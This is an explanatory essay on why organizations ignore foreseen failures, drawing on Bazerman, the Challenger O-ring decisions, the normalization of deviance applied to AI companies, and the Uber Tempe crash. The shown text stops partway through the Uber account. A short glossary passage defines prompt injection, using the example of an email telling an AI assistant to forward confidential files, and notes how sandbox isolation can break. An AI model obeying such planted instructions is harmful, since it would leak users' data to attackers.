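# Why organizations fail to act on widely anticipated AI failures

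## What counts as a foreseen failure, and the explanations for inaction

Organizations sometimes suffer harm that their own staff, outside experts or journalists had described well in advance. Sociologists, management scholars and safety engineers have studied such failures since the 1970s, mostly by reading inquiries into industrial accidents, corporate collapses and floods. There are now AI cases too, in which a company released or tested a system even though people inside or outside the company had already pointed out the weakness that later caused the harm.

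### Predictable surprises

Max Bazerman, a management scholar at Harvard, and his co-author Michael Watkins named the pattern in their 2004 book *Predictable Surprises*. A predictable surprise is a harmful event that catches an organization unprepared even though the organization already had the information needed to foresee it.

Their wordings differ on who must have had that information. IBTimes UK, in *UK floods*, quotes a broad version from the book, in which the event surprises "an individual or group" despite their prior awareness of the facts. Irons (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina as a Predictable Surprise*, quotes a stricter one, in which leaders "unquestionably had all the data and insight they needed". The difference matters because information is scattered in large organizations. The attacks of September 11, 2001 are one of the book's main examples, but Bazerman (2006), in *Climate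 Change as a Predictable Surprise*, writes that the FBI, the CIA, the aviation regulator and the White House each held only some of the relevant information, so it is doubtful that any one leader meets the stricter definition. The broad version is more useful because the engineer who knows of a fault is rarely the executive who decides what to do about it.

Bazerman and Watkins also describe the situation in which these events arise. Leaders know that a problem exists and will not solve itself, and people in the organization can see it getting worse. The downsides of fixing it are certain and immediate, while the benefits are uncertain and delayed. People tend to leave things alone out of habit as long as they work, and some people gain from inaction.

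Irons checked this description against the flooding of New Orleans in 2005. In 2001, the US emergency agency FEMA had ranked a hurricane there among the three most likely and most catastrophic disasters facing the country. The problem was also growing. The manager of a nearby levee district estimated in 2002 that land loss since 1965 had in effect brought the Gulf of Mexico about 20 miles closer. After the flood, Louisiana's governor said that nobody had predicted that the levees would fail "in the manner which occurred".

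People in charge often say that nobody could have known, and this is sometimes true as far as it goes. Bazerman accepts that nobody knew, and perhaps nobody could have known, that terrorists would fly four airliners at New York and Washington. But he argues that the US government knew enough to justify sealing cockpit doors, at a cost he puts at about $1 billion, whatever form an attack might take. It knew that airport screening was lax, that hijackers in 1994 had tried to fly an Air France plane into the Eiffel Tower, and that plotters in 1995 had planned to crash a light plane into CIA headquarters. A reasonable test for a foreseen failure is therefore whether the knowledge was specific enough to identify a remedy, which excludes vague warnings that something will go wrong eventually.

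### Causes, and the step at which a response breaks down

Bazerman and Watkins group the causes of inaction as cognitive, organizational or political, and argue that addressing only one kind leaves the others in place.

The cognitive causes are habits of individual judgment. People overestimate how good their future will be and how much of it they control. They judge fairness in their own favor, so each party honestly believes that someone else should bear the burden. They discount the future steeply. Many would take $20,000 today over $24,000 in a year, although a 20 percent return is very good. They also mind the harm they cause more than the harm they allow. Bazerman cites a 1990 experiment by Ritov and Baron about a disease expected to kill 10 children in 10,000 and a vaccine whose side effects would kill fewer. Many participants refused the vaccine, even when refusing meant five more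 deaths. People also spend little on preventing dangers they have never experienced and cannot picture.

These last two habits reinforce each other when a manager hears a warning about a product. Delaying the product would cause immediate, visible harm for which the manager is responsible, while the accident is a vague event that the manager would only fail to prevent. However, much of the evidence comes from individuals making judgments alone. Organizations have budgets, reviewers and written procedures, which can correct these habits or make them worse.

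The organizational causes are that departments work in silos, each with only part of the information, and that preventing the disaster is no particular person's job. Staff find it safest to do their own work and leave the rest. The political causes involve people who benefit from delay. A small group with a lot at stake tends to have more influence than a large group that cares only a little, and it can delay action simply by calling for more study. Bazerman's main example is climate change. He blames the oil, coal and car industries for lobbying against action and spreading confusion about the problem, a tactic the tobacco industry had used for decades.

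To diagnose a particular case, Bazerman and Watkins divide a successful response into three steps: recognizing the threat, prioritizing it highly enough against other demands, and mobilizing people and money to act on it. Bazerman argues that the Clinton administration recognized the weakness of airline security, because a commission under Vice President Gore had reported on it, but did not make it a priority, and that the Bush administration that followed failed to recognize the threat.

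Outsiders cannot always tell these steps apart. Bazerman suspects that officials who claimed not to see climate change did recognize it, and used doubt as a political justification for giving it low priority. Even one person's failure can be hard to classify. Busy people who half-notice something alarming may avoid learning more, he told the Harvard Gazette in *missed opportunities* (2014). Whether they failed to notice or noticed and failed to act is, he said, "often somewhere in the middle". It helps to consider each party separately. Clinton and Gore may well have recognized climate change and given it high priority, but Congress had not, so they could not mobilize a response.

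### Turner's failures of foresight

The sociologist Barry Turner had reached a related view a generation earlier. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) compared the public inquiries into three disasters and found common features, including rigid institutional beliefs, neglect of complaints from outsiders, and a tendency to play down danger as it emerged. These accumulate during what he called an incubation stage, sometimes for years, until an event sets off the disaster. He called such cases "failures of foresight". Choo (2008) recounts in *Organizational disasters* that Turner also studied 84 accident reports the British government had published over eleven years and found four common patterns: people held wrong assumptions, could not handle the amount of information in a complex situation, overlooked breaches of precautions because the rules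 were unclear, or were reluctant to fear the worst.

Turner's theory of failures of foresight mostly covers warnings that people missed or misread. In a passage from his 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*, quoted in the retrospective *Barry Turner*, he says he would be more inclined to call an incident an accident than a disaster if its only cause was a poor response to a warning that someone had recognized. Bazerman and Watkins also want to explain why leaders fail to act on problems they have recognized.

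Choo's cases include both failures to recognize warnings and failures to act on them. Enron's directors received more than a dozen red flags but did not see them as warnings, because they had come to regard the company's accounting methods as a normal part of its business. The drug company Merck had a written warning about its painkiller Vioxx. In a trial published in 2000, heart attacks and strokes were four times as common among people taking Vioxx as among those taking a competing drug, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen was protecting people. This was somewhat plausible, since a comparison of two drugs cannot show by itself which one is responsible for the difference, and it made it easier for Merck to keep selling Vioxx. But the company's chief scientist had told colleagues that the risks of Vioxx "are clearly there". Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after a further trial found twice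 the rate of heart attacks and strokes seen on a placebo.

The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 was a failure of mobilization. Staff who had seen debris strike the wing asked three times for pictures of the damage. Mission managers refused, partly because the requests had not come through the proper channels.

### How often the hazard was already known

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) examines Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima, Bhopal and the *Challenger* shuttle, which many people regard as freak accidents, and concludes that the hazards were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon". The causes it lists include incentives that reward growth, constant rush, and a culture in which nobody wants bad news. Its example of such a culture is Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's risk department ran a stress test that showed its bonds were vulnerable to a rise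 in interest rates, and responded by changing core assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, the bank had to sell bonds at a loss, which triggered the run that destroyed it.

The paper reviews selected cases, so it cannot show how often a known hazard ends in disaster. Accident research generally has this problem. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whom *Barry Turner* quotes, pointed out that investigators examine only the systems that failed, never those with the same characteristics that did not. Banks that adjusted an inconvenient model and survived may far outnumber those that did so and collapsed.

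Some hazards were not known in advance. Kroll and colleagues include disasters in which every component worked as intended and the harm came from interactions that nobody had foreseen. Perrow traced most accidents in risky systems to a major failure that someone could have prevented, but "a substantial minority" to small failures that combined in ways nobody expected. Still, the evidence suggests that people often knew of the hazard before famous disasters, so the claim that "nobody could have known" is worth checking each time.

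### Agents, sandboxes, prompt injection and tail risk

Four terms come up repeatedly in discussions of AI failures.

An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending email, with little step-by-step supervision. A chatbot can draft a refund letter for a person to send, but an agent with access to the payment system can issue the refund itself, so its mistakes can take effect before anyone checks them.

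A sandbox is an isolated computer environment meant to keep a program or agent from affecting anything outside it. Developers use sandboxes to test software they do not yet trust. A single overlooked network connection can break that isolation.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions in text that an AI system reads, such as an email or web page, and the system follows them. For example, an email might tell the recipient's AI assistant to forward confidential files to an outside address. Attackers can do this without a password, as long as they can put text where the system will read it.

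A tail risk is the risk of a loss that is unlikely in any one year but would be very large. The name refers to the thin far end, or tail, of a probability distribution. A few years without such a loss provide very little evidence about the risk, because both safe and unsafe organizations should expect them.

### The manager who stays three years

An organization can leave a tail risk untreated even when everyone agrees on the numbers. Suppose a company has a 1 percent chance each year of losing $50 million, for an average loss of 0.01 × $50 million = $500,000 a year. A control that removes the risk costs $300,000 a year, so buying it would save the company an average of $200,000 a year.

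A manager who pays for the control out of a departmental budget may expect to move on after three years. Without the control, the chance of three years with no loss is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97 percent. Buying it would therefore usually make no visible difference. To the manager it looks like $900,000 spent on nothing, and no one can point to the disaster it prevented. Bazerman observes that leaders are unlikely to be rewarded for avoiding a disaster that the public never knew was possible. The next manager faces the same choice. Without the control, it takes about 69 years, or 23 such managers in a row, for the chance of at least one loss to reach 50 percent.

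Budgets can produce this result even when no manager is short-sighted. Bazerman describes a leading American university that, when renovating its buildings, did not choose the products that would cost least in the long run. The construction budget favored low upfront costs and excluded later energy bills, so the university passed up returns that its finance office would have gladly earned on the endowment. Harvard addressed this problem by creating a central account to pay for worthwhile projects that its colleges might overlook under short-term budget pressure.

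The weak point of the example is the 1 percent estimate. The control pays for itself only if the yearly chance of the loss is above 0.6 percent, and for a new technology nobody knows the figure that precisely. A manager who honestly believes it is 0.5 percent is right to refuse the control, judging by the average loss alone. Three years without a loss would not show which estimate is right, since the probability of that is 97 percent if the yearly chance is 1 percent and 98.5 percent if it is 0.5 percent. But a company that a $50 million loss would bankrupt should pay more than the average loss to avoid it.

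### Six explanations for the same decision

Someone who sees only that the manager declined the control could explain it in any of these ways:

- Bias: the manager treats a 1 percent chance as zero, or cannot picture the loss.
- Gradual drift: the department skipped a precaution once, nothing bad followed, and skipping it became routine, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan, writing about NASA, calls the normalization of deviance.
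- Blocked information: an engineer knows the risk, but the warning never reaches the manager, sometimes through what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, in which the division of labor keeps it away without anyone hiding it.
- Misplaced incentives: the manager understands the risk perfectly well and gains nothing by removing it.
- Deliberate calculation: the company has compared the costs and prefers to run the risk, perhaps because most of the $50 million would fall on customers or strangers.
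- Reasonable refusal: on the evidence available at the time, the warning did not justify the expense.

Researchers have begun to apply several of these explanations to AI companies. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that companies can drift without negligence or malice, even while completing all their safety procedures. Its argument rests on a comparison with three earlier technological disasters, which shows a resemblance but not how far any AI company has actually drifted. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the organizational psychologist Cristina Banks described one way information gets blocked. An employer that rewards people for being accident-free may teach them to stop reporting accidents. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgments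 of 272 experts, supports the incentives explanation. The experts judged one set of parties most vulnerable to AI risks and another most responsible for addressing them, and the study concludes that without outside constraints the responsible parties have "structural reasons not to act".

Bazerman warns against settling on a single cause, and several of these explanations can hold at once, but they leave different evidence. A biased manager should have changed the decision when shown the arithmetic, whereas a manager responding to incentives should have changed it only if prevention was paid for from another budget. If information was blocked, the warning will be in the engineer's files but not the manager's. Drift shows up as a series of small relaxations, each separately approved, and deliberate calculation may survive as a memo comparing the cost of prevention with the cost of the accident.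 Reasonable refusal is the hardest to establish afterwards, because it depends on how the warning compared with all the others the same person received that came to nothing, and organizations seldom keep a record of those.

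## The Challenger launch: how a known fault came to be accepted

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters. NASA engineers had objected to the joint's design since 1977, and on the night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the booster advised against flying in the cold. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident published the history of the joint in 1986. Diane Vaughan spent years studying the underlying documents for her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. The two accounts share most of their facts but give different explanations for why NASA kept flying.

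### The joint and its history

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built each booster from steel cases stacked end to end, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint behind a layer of heat-resistant putty. Neither organization expected hot gas to touch the rings.

In a 1977 test, engineers pressurized a case with water and found that the metal parts of the joint bent apart, although Thiokol had calculated that they would press together. Such a gap can keep the backup ring from touching the metal. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign. The first, in 1978, warned of "catastrophic failure", and the second, a year later, called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The Commission found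 no reply to either. Thiokol doubted that the test showed a serious problem and apparently never received the memos.

The dispute was an ordinary one between engineers about a test result until the shuttle began flying and the rings came back damaged.

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | On the second flight, hot gas ate 0.053 inch into a primary ring. | Nobody raised it at the headquarters review before the next flight, and Marshall did not log it as a problem. |
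| December 1982 to March 1983 | New tests convinced Marshall's managers that the backup ring might not seal. | They reclassified the joint as a single point of failure. Headquarters waived the rule requiring a backup about a week before the next launch. |
| February 1984 | Two primary rings eroded on one flight. | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inch and cited a laboratory test in which a ring missing 0.095 inch still sealed. NASA kept flying. |
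| January 1985 | At 53°F, the coldest launch so far, soot got past primary rings, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time. | Thiokol reported that cold made this more likely and called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable". |
| April to July 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inch. Its backup eroded too. | Marshall imposed a formal launch constraint. Its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it for six flights in a row. |

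The 1984 decision replaced the original standard, under which any erosion was a departure from the design. Erosion was now acceptable up to a calculated limit, with a margin of about 5 percent. In April 1985, a primary nozzle ring eroded to nearly twice that limit. Thiokol had assumed in its calculation that the primary ring would seal, but this one had not.

Engineers blamed the leak check, a compressed-air test done before launch, because its pressure was too low to reveal a bad seal hidden by the putty. They raised the pressure, but the high-pressure air also blew holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas could pass through those holes and burn the rings. The joints between cases were damaged on one of the first nine flights. After the test pressure for those joints went up to 200 pounds per square inch in early 1984, they were damaged on more than half of missions. Both Thiokol and NASA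 knew about this side effect and accepted it because they wanted proof before each launch that the rings were seated.

By the summer of 1985 some of the people who knew the problem best were alarmed. Thiokol had tested how quickly a squeezed O-ring springs back to follow moving metal. At 100°F the ring kept contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. In July Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice president in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The company set up a task force, which soon complained that it could not get help from other departments. In December a Thiokol manager, Brian Russell, asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although the task force was still looking for a fix. When the Commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do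 it." Staff at Marshall marked the problem closed on January 23, 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy later testified that the entry was an error.

### The teleconference of January 27

The forecast for launch time the next morning was about 26°F. Thiokol's engineers prepared charts that afternoon and presented them by telephone that evening to NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight.

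George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that the shuttle might not fly until April under such a rule. He had a point about the rule, but the engineers did not need a permanent one to postpone a single flight, and earlier that evening Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon. Someone also pointed out that soot had got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the cold flight was much worse, but he could not quantify his concern when asked.

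Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went over the evidence again until they saw that nobody was listening. The senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to recommend the launch. They reasoned that the primary ring could withstand losing three times as much rubber as in the worst case so far, and that the backup would seal if the primary did not. NASA had formally stopped counting on the backup three years earlier, although according to its analysis the backup might still work in the first moments of ignition.

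Lund told the Commission that Thiokol was used to defending its claim that a booster was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not. The burden of proof had moved from those who wanted to launch to those who wanted to wait. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he could not have proved that the seals would fail, since five of them held even on *Challenger*'s last flight.

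The joint was at 31°F when *Challenger* lifted off. The crew, who bore the risk, had no part in the argument. The chief of the astronaut office later called the joint "the secret seal", because no one he knew had known about it.

### How an exception becomes the standard

When Vaughan began her research she expected to find misconduct, she told Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025). She found people following their procedures. Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), summarizes the book and describes how the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters went through the same sequence again and again:

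1. Engineers find damage they had not predicted and treat it as an increase in risk.
2. They investigate and identify a cause that seems particular to that flight, such as a hole in the putty.
3. They correct it, or show by test and calculation that the joint can tolerate it.
4. They record the damage as an acceptable risk, and each level of management approves the next launch.
5. The shuttle returns safely, and the amount of damage they accepted becomes the baseline for judging the next case.

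This process is called the normalization of deviance. To those involved, each pass through the sequence looked like competent engineering. The shuttle was a new kind of vehicle and reusable, so everyone expected it to come back needing repairs. The damage grew in small steps, with undamaged flights in between. The engineers also had measurements to support their judgment, and their organization trusted numbers over intuition. They sometimes felt uneasy about not fully understanding the joint, but the lengthy tests that might have settled the matter would have stopped the flights that paid for the program.

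The Commission lists erosion, soot or heating on at least one ring in nine of the ten flights between January 1985 and the accident. Most of it was in the nozzle joints, which engineers analyzed separately from the joints between cases, where *Challenger* failed. Vaughan writes that most launches had no booster anomalies, but that describes the early years better than the last one. Analyzing the joints separately had a technical basis, but it also meant that the worst failure of 1985 did not count against the case joints. Sally Ride, the astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not put a launch constraint on both kinds of joint. He said he had not really thought about it, then explained that a damaged backup ring had seemed new and more serious.

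The damage to the nozzle joint in April 1985 was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, through luck or a last safeguard. A near miss can be taken as evidence that the system works, because the backup held, or as a warning that only one thin ring prevented a disaster. The management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in experiments that people who learn of a near miss rate the manager's decision more favorably and take more risk afterwards. If that holds in real organizations, near misses can speed up a program when they should slow it down. NASA's response was more mixed, since the same near miss led to a formal constraint and a task force as well as six waivers.

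### What 24 safe flights could show

The safe flights were weak evidence. Suppose the chance of disaster is the same on every flight, call it p, and that flights are independent. The chance of 24 flights without a disaster is then (1 − p)^24. A standard way to ask how large p could still be is to find the value at which such a clean record would turn up only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^24 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

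The 95 percent upper bound is therefore about 12 percent per flight, or roughly one disaster in every eight or nine launches. A quick approximation for n flights is 3/n, which gives 12.5 percent for 24 flights. It works because the bound p satisfies n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, where ln 0.05 is very nearly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p.

The 12 percent figure is a risk that the record could not rule out, not an estimate of the actual risk. Like the manager's three years without a loss, the record was too short to distinguish moderate risks from tiny ones. A shuttle with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster on each flight would complete 24 flights safely 79 percent of the time. The calculation also assumes that the next flight resembles the earlier ones, but *Challenger*'s joint was 22 degrees colder than any before it.

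The flights contained better evidence than the count of survivors, but nobody at the teleconference had put it together, although the engineers had all the numbers they needed. The participants compared temperatures only for flights with damage to the joints between cases, which ran from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, it found that all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, against three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest is about 0.3 percent (7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21). That somewhat overstates the case, because the dividing line was chosen after looking at the data.

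The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) did this more carefully. They fitted logistic regressions, which estimate how the probability of an event changes with another quantity, to data from the 23 launches whose boosters could be inspected. They found strong evidence of a temperature effect. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic failure of a joint between cases was at least 13 percent at 31°F and about 2 percent at 60°F. By those estimates, a short wait for warmer weather would have removed most of the danger without any redesign.

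The estimate of a 13 percent risk at 31°F is rough because it extends the curve well below the coldest data point. If it is right, about seven out of eight launches in that cold would have survived. After a successful launch at 31°F, Thiokol's engineers would have found it even harder to argue for a limit of 53°F.

### Did the managers knowingly gamble?

The usual explanation after the accident was that NASA's managers had knowingly gambled. Criminologists call this the amoral calculator model, in which managers weigh the gains from breaking a rule against the likely penalty and break it if the gains are larger. NASA had an obvious motive, because it had sold the shuttle to Congress as a vehicle that would largely pay for itself by carrying satellites, and each delay cost money. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer". According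 to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission found that managers had failed to prevent a predictable accident whose cause they knew or should have known.

Vaughan rejects the idea that the launch was a gamble. She points out that the engineers had themselves recommended flying after each incident for years. She reports that all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the teleconference expecting more damage to the rings, but no catastrophe. A gamble would also have made little economic sense. Losing a shuttle and its crew would cost the program far more than waiting for a warm afternoon, so even a selfish manager who believed the risk was 13 percent should have waited. The launch makes sense as a calculation only if the managers thought the risk was very small, which leaves the question of why they thought so.

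Part of her answer is structural secrecy. Senior officials depended on summaries from the people who worked on each of the shuttle's roughly 60 million parts. In February 1985 an 18-page analysis of O-ring damage, which included a warning about cold, was cut to one page before it reached headquarters, and the warning was lost. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle program from Houston, told the Commission of other gaps. Marshall did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so no one wrote the reports that would have alerted his office. Marshall and headquarters dealt directly with each other over money for new test casings, so he did not see that either. During the teleconference, Thiokol's managers muted their line while they argued with their engineers, and NASA's managers never learned that the engineers still objected.

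Structural secrecy explains less of what happened that night. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, advised his superior Stanley Reinartz to alert Aldrich. Reinartz decided against it. He and Mulloy later called Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that his level had resolved the issue and that no rule required him to report it. The Commission thought Marshall's managers tended to keep problems to themselves, and found that the failure to report the 1985 launch constraint to Aldrich's level violated NASA's requirements. Vaughan maintains that the Commission misunderstood the rules and that nobody broke them.

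Whichever is right about the rules, Reinartz had a choice and did not pass the information on. He may have acted in good faith, believing that the matter was closed, but the division of labor was only part of the obstacle. Lund's testimony and the remark about hats also suggest that pressure from the customer changed what Thiokol's managers were willing to conclude. Vaughan allows for this. She thinks production pressure shaped what seemed reasonable to people before they consciously weighed the consequences.

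The disagreement matters for prevention because threats of punishment might deter a manager who gambles but would have little effect on one who sincerely believes the joint is safe. Vaughan later served with the board that investigated the loss of *Columbia*, whose findings were similar to those on *Challenger*. "I can't believe we did this again," a woman told her in tears at a NASA lunch afterwards, according to Columbia Magazine.

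### The comparison with AI companies

Several writers have applied Vaughan's idea to AI. The security researcher Johann Rehberger, for example, applies it to products that vendors ship with a known weakness. The most developed version is *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, which Emilio Barkett and three colleagues published in September 2026. It describes four mechanisms in the *Challenger* disaster, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and argues that all four now operate together in the leading AI companies.

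Production pressure comes from competition between companies and between the United States and China, and staff who want to delay a release must overcome those who want to proceed. Prior success gives false assurance when a model passes its tests and causes no visible disaster, and the company takes this as evidence that both the model and the tests are sound. Structural secrecy arises because safety and product teams are separate, and their findings may not reach the people who decide on releases. The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight, since AI companies largely write their own safety policies, run the tests and judge the results.

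The 737 MAX is the paper's main example of eroded oversight. Boeing put larger engines on an old airframe, which changed how the plane handled, and added software called MCAS that compensated by pushing the nose down. MCAS was at first a minor system for rare situations, but Boeing then gave it more control over the plane and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Boeing employees acting for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, did much of the safety analysis, and FAA managers overruled some of their own engineers who raised concerns. Kroll and colleagues recount that Boeing also cited past success, telling regulators that the system had worked in a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways. Faulty sensor data triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed. Unlike NASA's review boards, the FAA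 had partly become a participant in the decisions it was supposed to check.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* proposes remedies for each mechanism. Safety staff should report outside the chain of command that is under pressure to ship, and managers in that chain should not be able to override a safety decision to stop a release. Anyone who raises a safety objection should get a written answer, and the objection should also be escalated by a separate route. Before a release, staff should hold a pre-mortem, in which they imagine that the product has failed and write down the decisions that could have led to the failure. Companies should widen a release at each stage only if they have positive evidence that doing so is safe, so that the burden of proof doesn't reverse as it did for Lund.

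Some of these measures would probably have helped NASA. A rule requiring written answers would have made someone at Marshall respond to Ray's memos in 1978 and 1979. A safety official on the teleconference might have asked who still objected, but the Commission found that nobody had thought to invite one. It is less clear that authority to stop the launch would have helped. Thiokol in effect had that authority, since Hardy had said he would not fly against its advice, but it gave way because it depended on NASA's business. NASA also had review boards whose job was to challenge the engineers' analysis, but they knew only what those engineers told them. Independent authority is therefore of limited use without independent information, and much of that information about AI models exists only inside the companies that develop them.

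The analogy is weaker as a diagnosis of AI companies today. NASA had a written standard of no erosion, and investigators could measure each departure from it in thousandths of an inch. AI companies have few standards that old or that exact, so it is often unclear what would count as a departure. The paper concedes this, and also that people in AI talk about such risks far more than people at NASA or Boeing did. Much of its case about AI rests on published policies, other scholars' arguments and statements by researchers who resigned, rather than on records of how any company made a series of decisions. Its three historical cases all ended in disaster. The paper says that they were chosen for their thorough records, and that they show how drift works but not how often it ends badly.

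The arithmetic of past success only partly carries over to AI. An AI company may have millions of uses without a disaster, compared with NASA's 24 flights, so the 3/n upper bound on the risk per use is tiny. But the company also expects millions more uses. After n safe uses, the bound still allows about three disasters in the next n, and the count arguably starts again with each new model.

The paper acknowledges that it has no conclusive evidence of drift, since the public evidence also fits organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. It suggests comparing successive versions of the companies' safety policies to tell the two apart. A learning company's policies should change when new safety information arrives, while a drifting company's should loosen when a competitor releases something. Nobody had a comparable record for the O-rings until the Commission laid out the whole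 series of waivers side by side, but the AI companies' policies are already public, so researchers could start comparing them now.

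## Uber's self-driving test car and the 2018 death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

NASA came to accept damaged O-rings over several years, but Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, was only about three years old at the time of the crash. Its managers and engineers made several separate decisions, most for technical or practical reasons, and each left more of the safety work to one person. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates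 accidents but does not assign legal blame.

### What the software detected

The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was traveling at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Its sensors detected Herzberg when she was roughly 350 feet ahead.

| Seconds before impact | What the software detected | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, by radar | Predicted no path and saw no conflict |
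| 5.2 | An unknown object, by lidar (a laser sensor) | Assumed it was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Sometimes a vehicle, sometimes an unknown object | Switched between "stationary" and "driving along the next lane" |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Assumed it was stationary, then that it was riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognized an emergency and held back braking for one second |
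| 0.2 | A bicycle, still in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software predicted an object's movement from its recent positions and from a goal typical of its category. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along it. Whenever the software changed an object's category, it discarded the earlier positions. It therefore processed a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, usually treating each as stationary at first.

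Uber's software also assigned no goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that such a person would cross only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian and measuring her speed, and it never classified Herzberg as one. The NTSB treats this as a limitation of a system still in development. But Uber knew that people crossed roads this way and left operators to handle the hazard. Its trainers used motorized dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers on the road.

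### Why the car did not brake

Volvo had fitted the car with a system that detects pedestrians, warns the driver and brakes automatically, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a British test center, Thatcham Research, repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

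Uber's own software could brake too, within limits. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than about 0.71 g (71 percent of the acceleration due to gravity), the software waited one second without alerting the operator. The delay gave the software time to check for a false alarm, or the operator time to take over. If a crash was by then unavoidable within those limits, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

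Uber said it wanted to prevent violent maneuvers in response to hazards that did not exist. The concern was reasonable. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode since September 2016, another vehicle rear-ended Uber's car, although the figures do not show how many of these collisions followed needless braking. Still, developers who cannot yet trust a car's emergency braking need another safeguard, and Uber relied on the operator.

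### One operator instead of two

Until the fall of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record the software's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made recording easier and that the change let it run more cars. Business Insider reported that some employees had warned managers that a lone operator might lose concentration over long periods. An Uber spokesperson replied that the second employee's role had been to collect feedback, not to ensure safety. Even if that was the second employee's role, a colleague in the passenger seat would probably have noticed that a television show was playing. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two people.

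To put a second person in each car, Uber could have doubled its 254 operators in Tempe. At an assumed $60,000 a year each, the new hires would have cost roughly $15 million a year. The Information, a technology news site, put Uber's total investment in self-driving at around $2.5 billion over five years, so the extra staff would have added about 3 percent to an average year's spending. Without new hires, Uber would have had to run fewer cars and test more slowly.

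The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On her last trip she looked down toward the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB calls this automation complacency, the tendency of people who supervise a reliable machine to stop watching it closely, and notes that it gets worse as the machine improves. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

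Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the video unless somebody reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Its rules made using a phone at the wheel a firing offense, but Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine.

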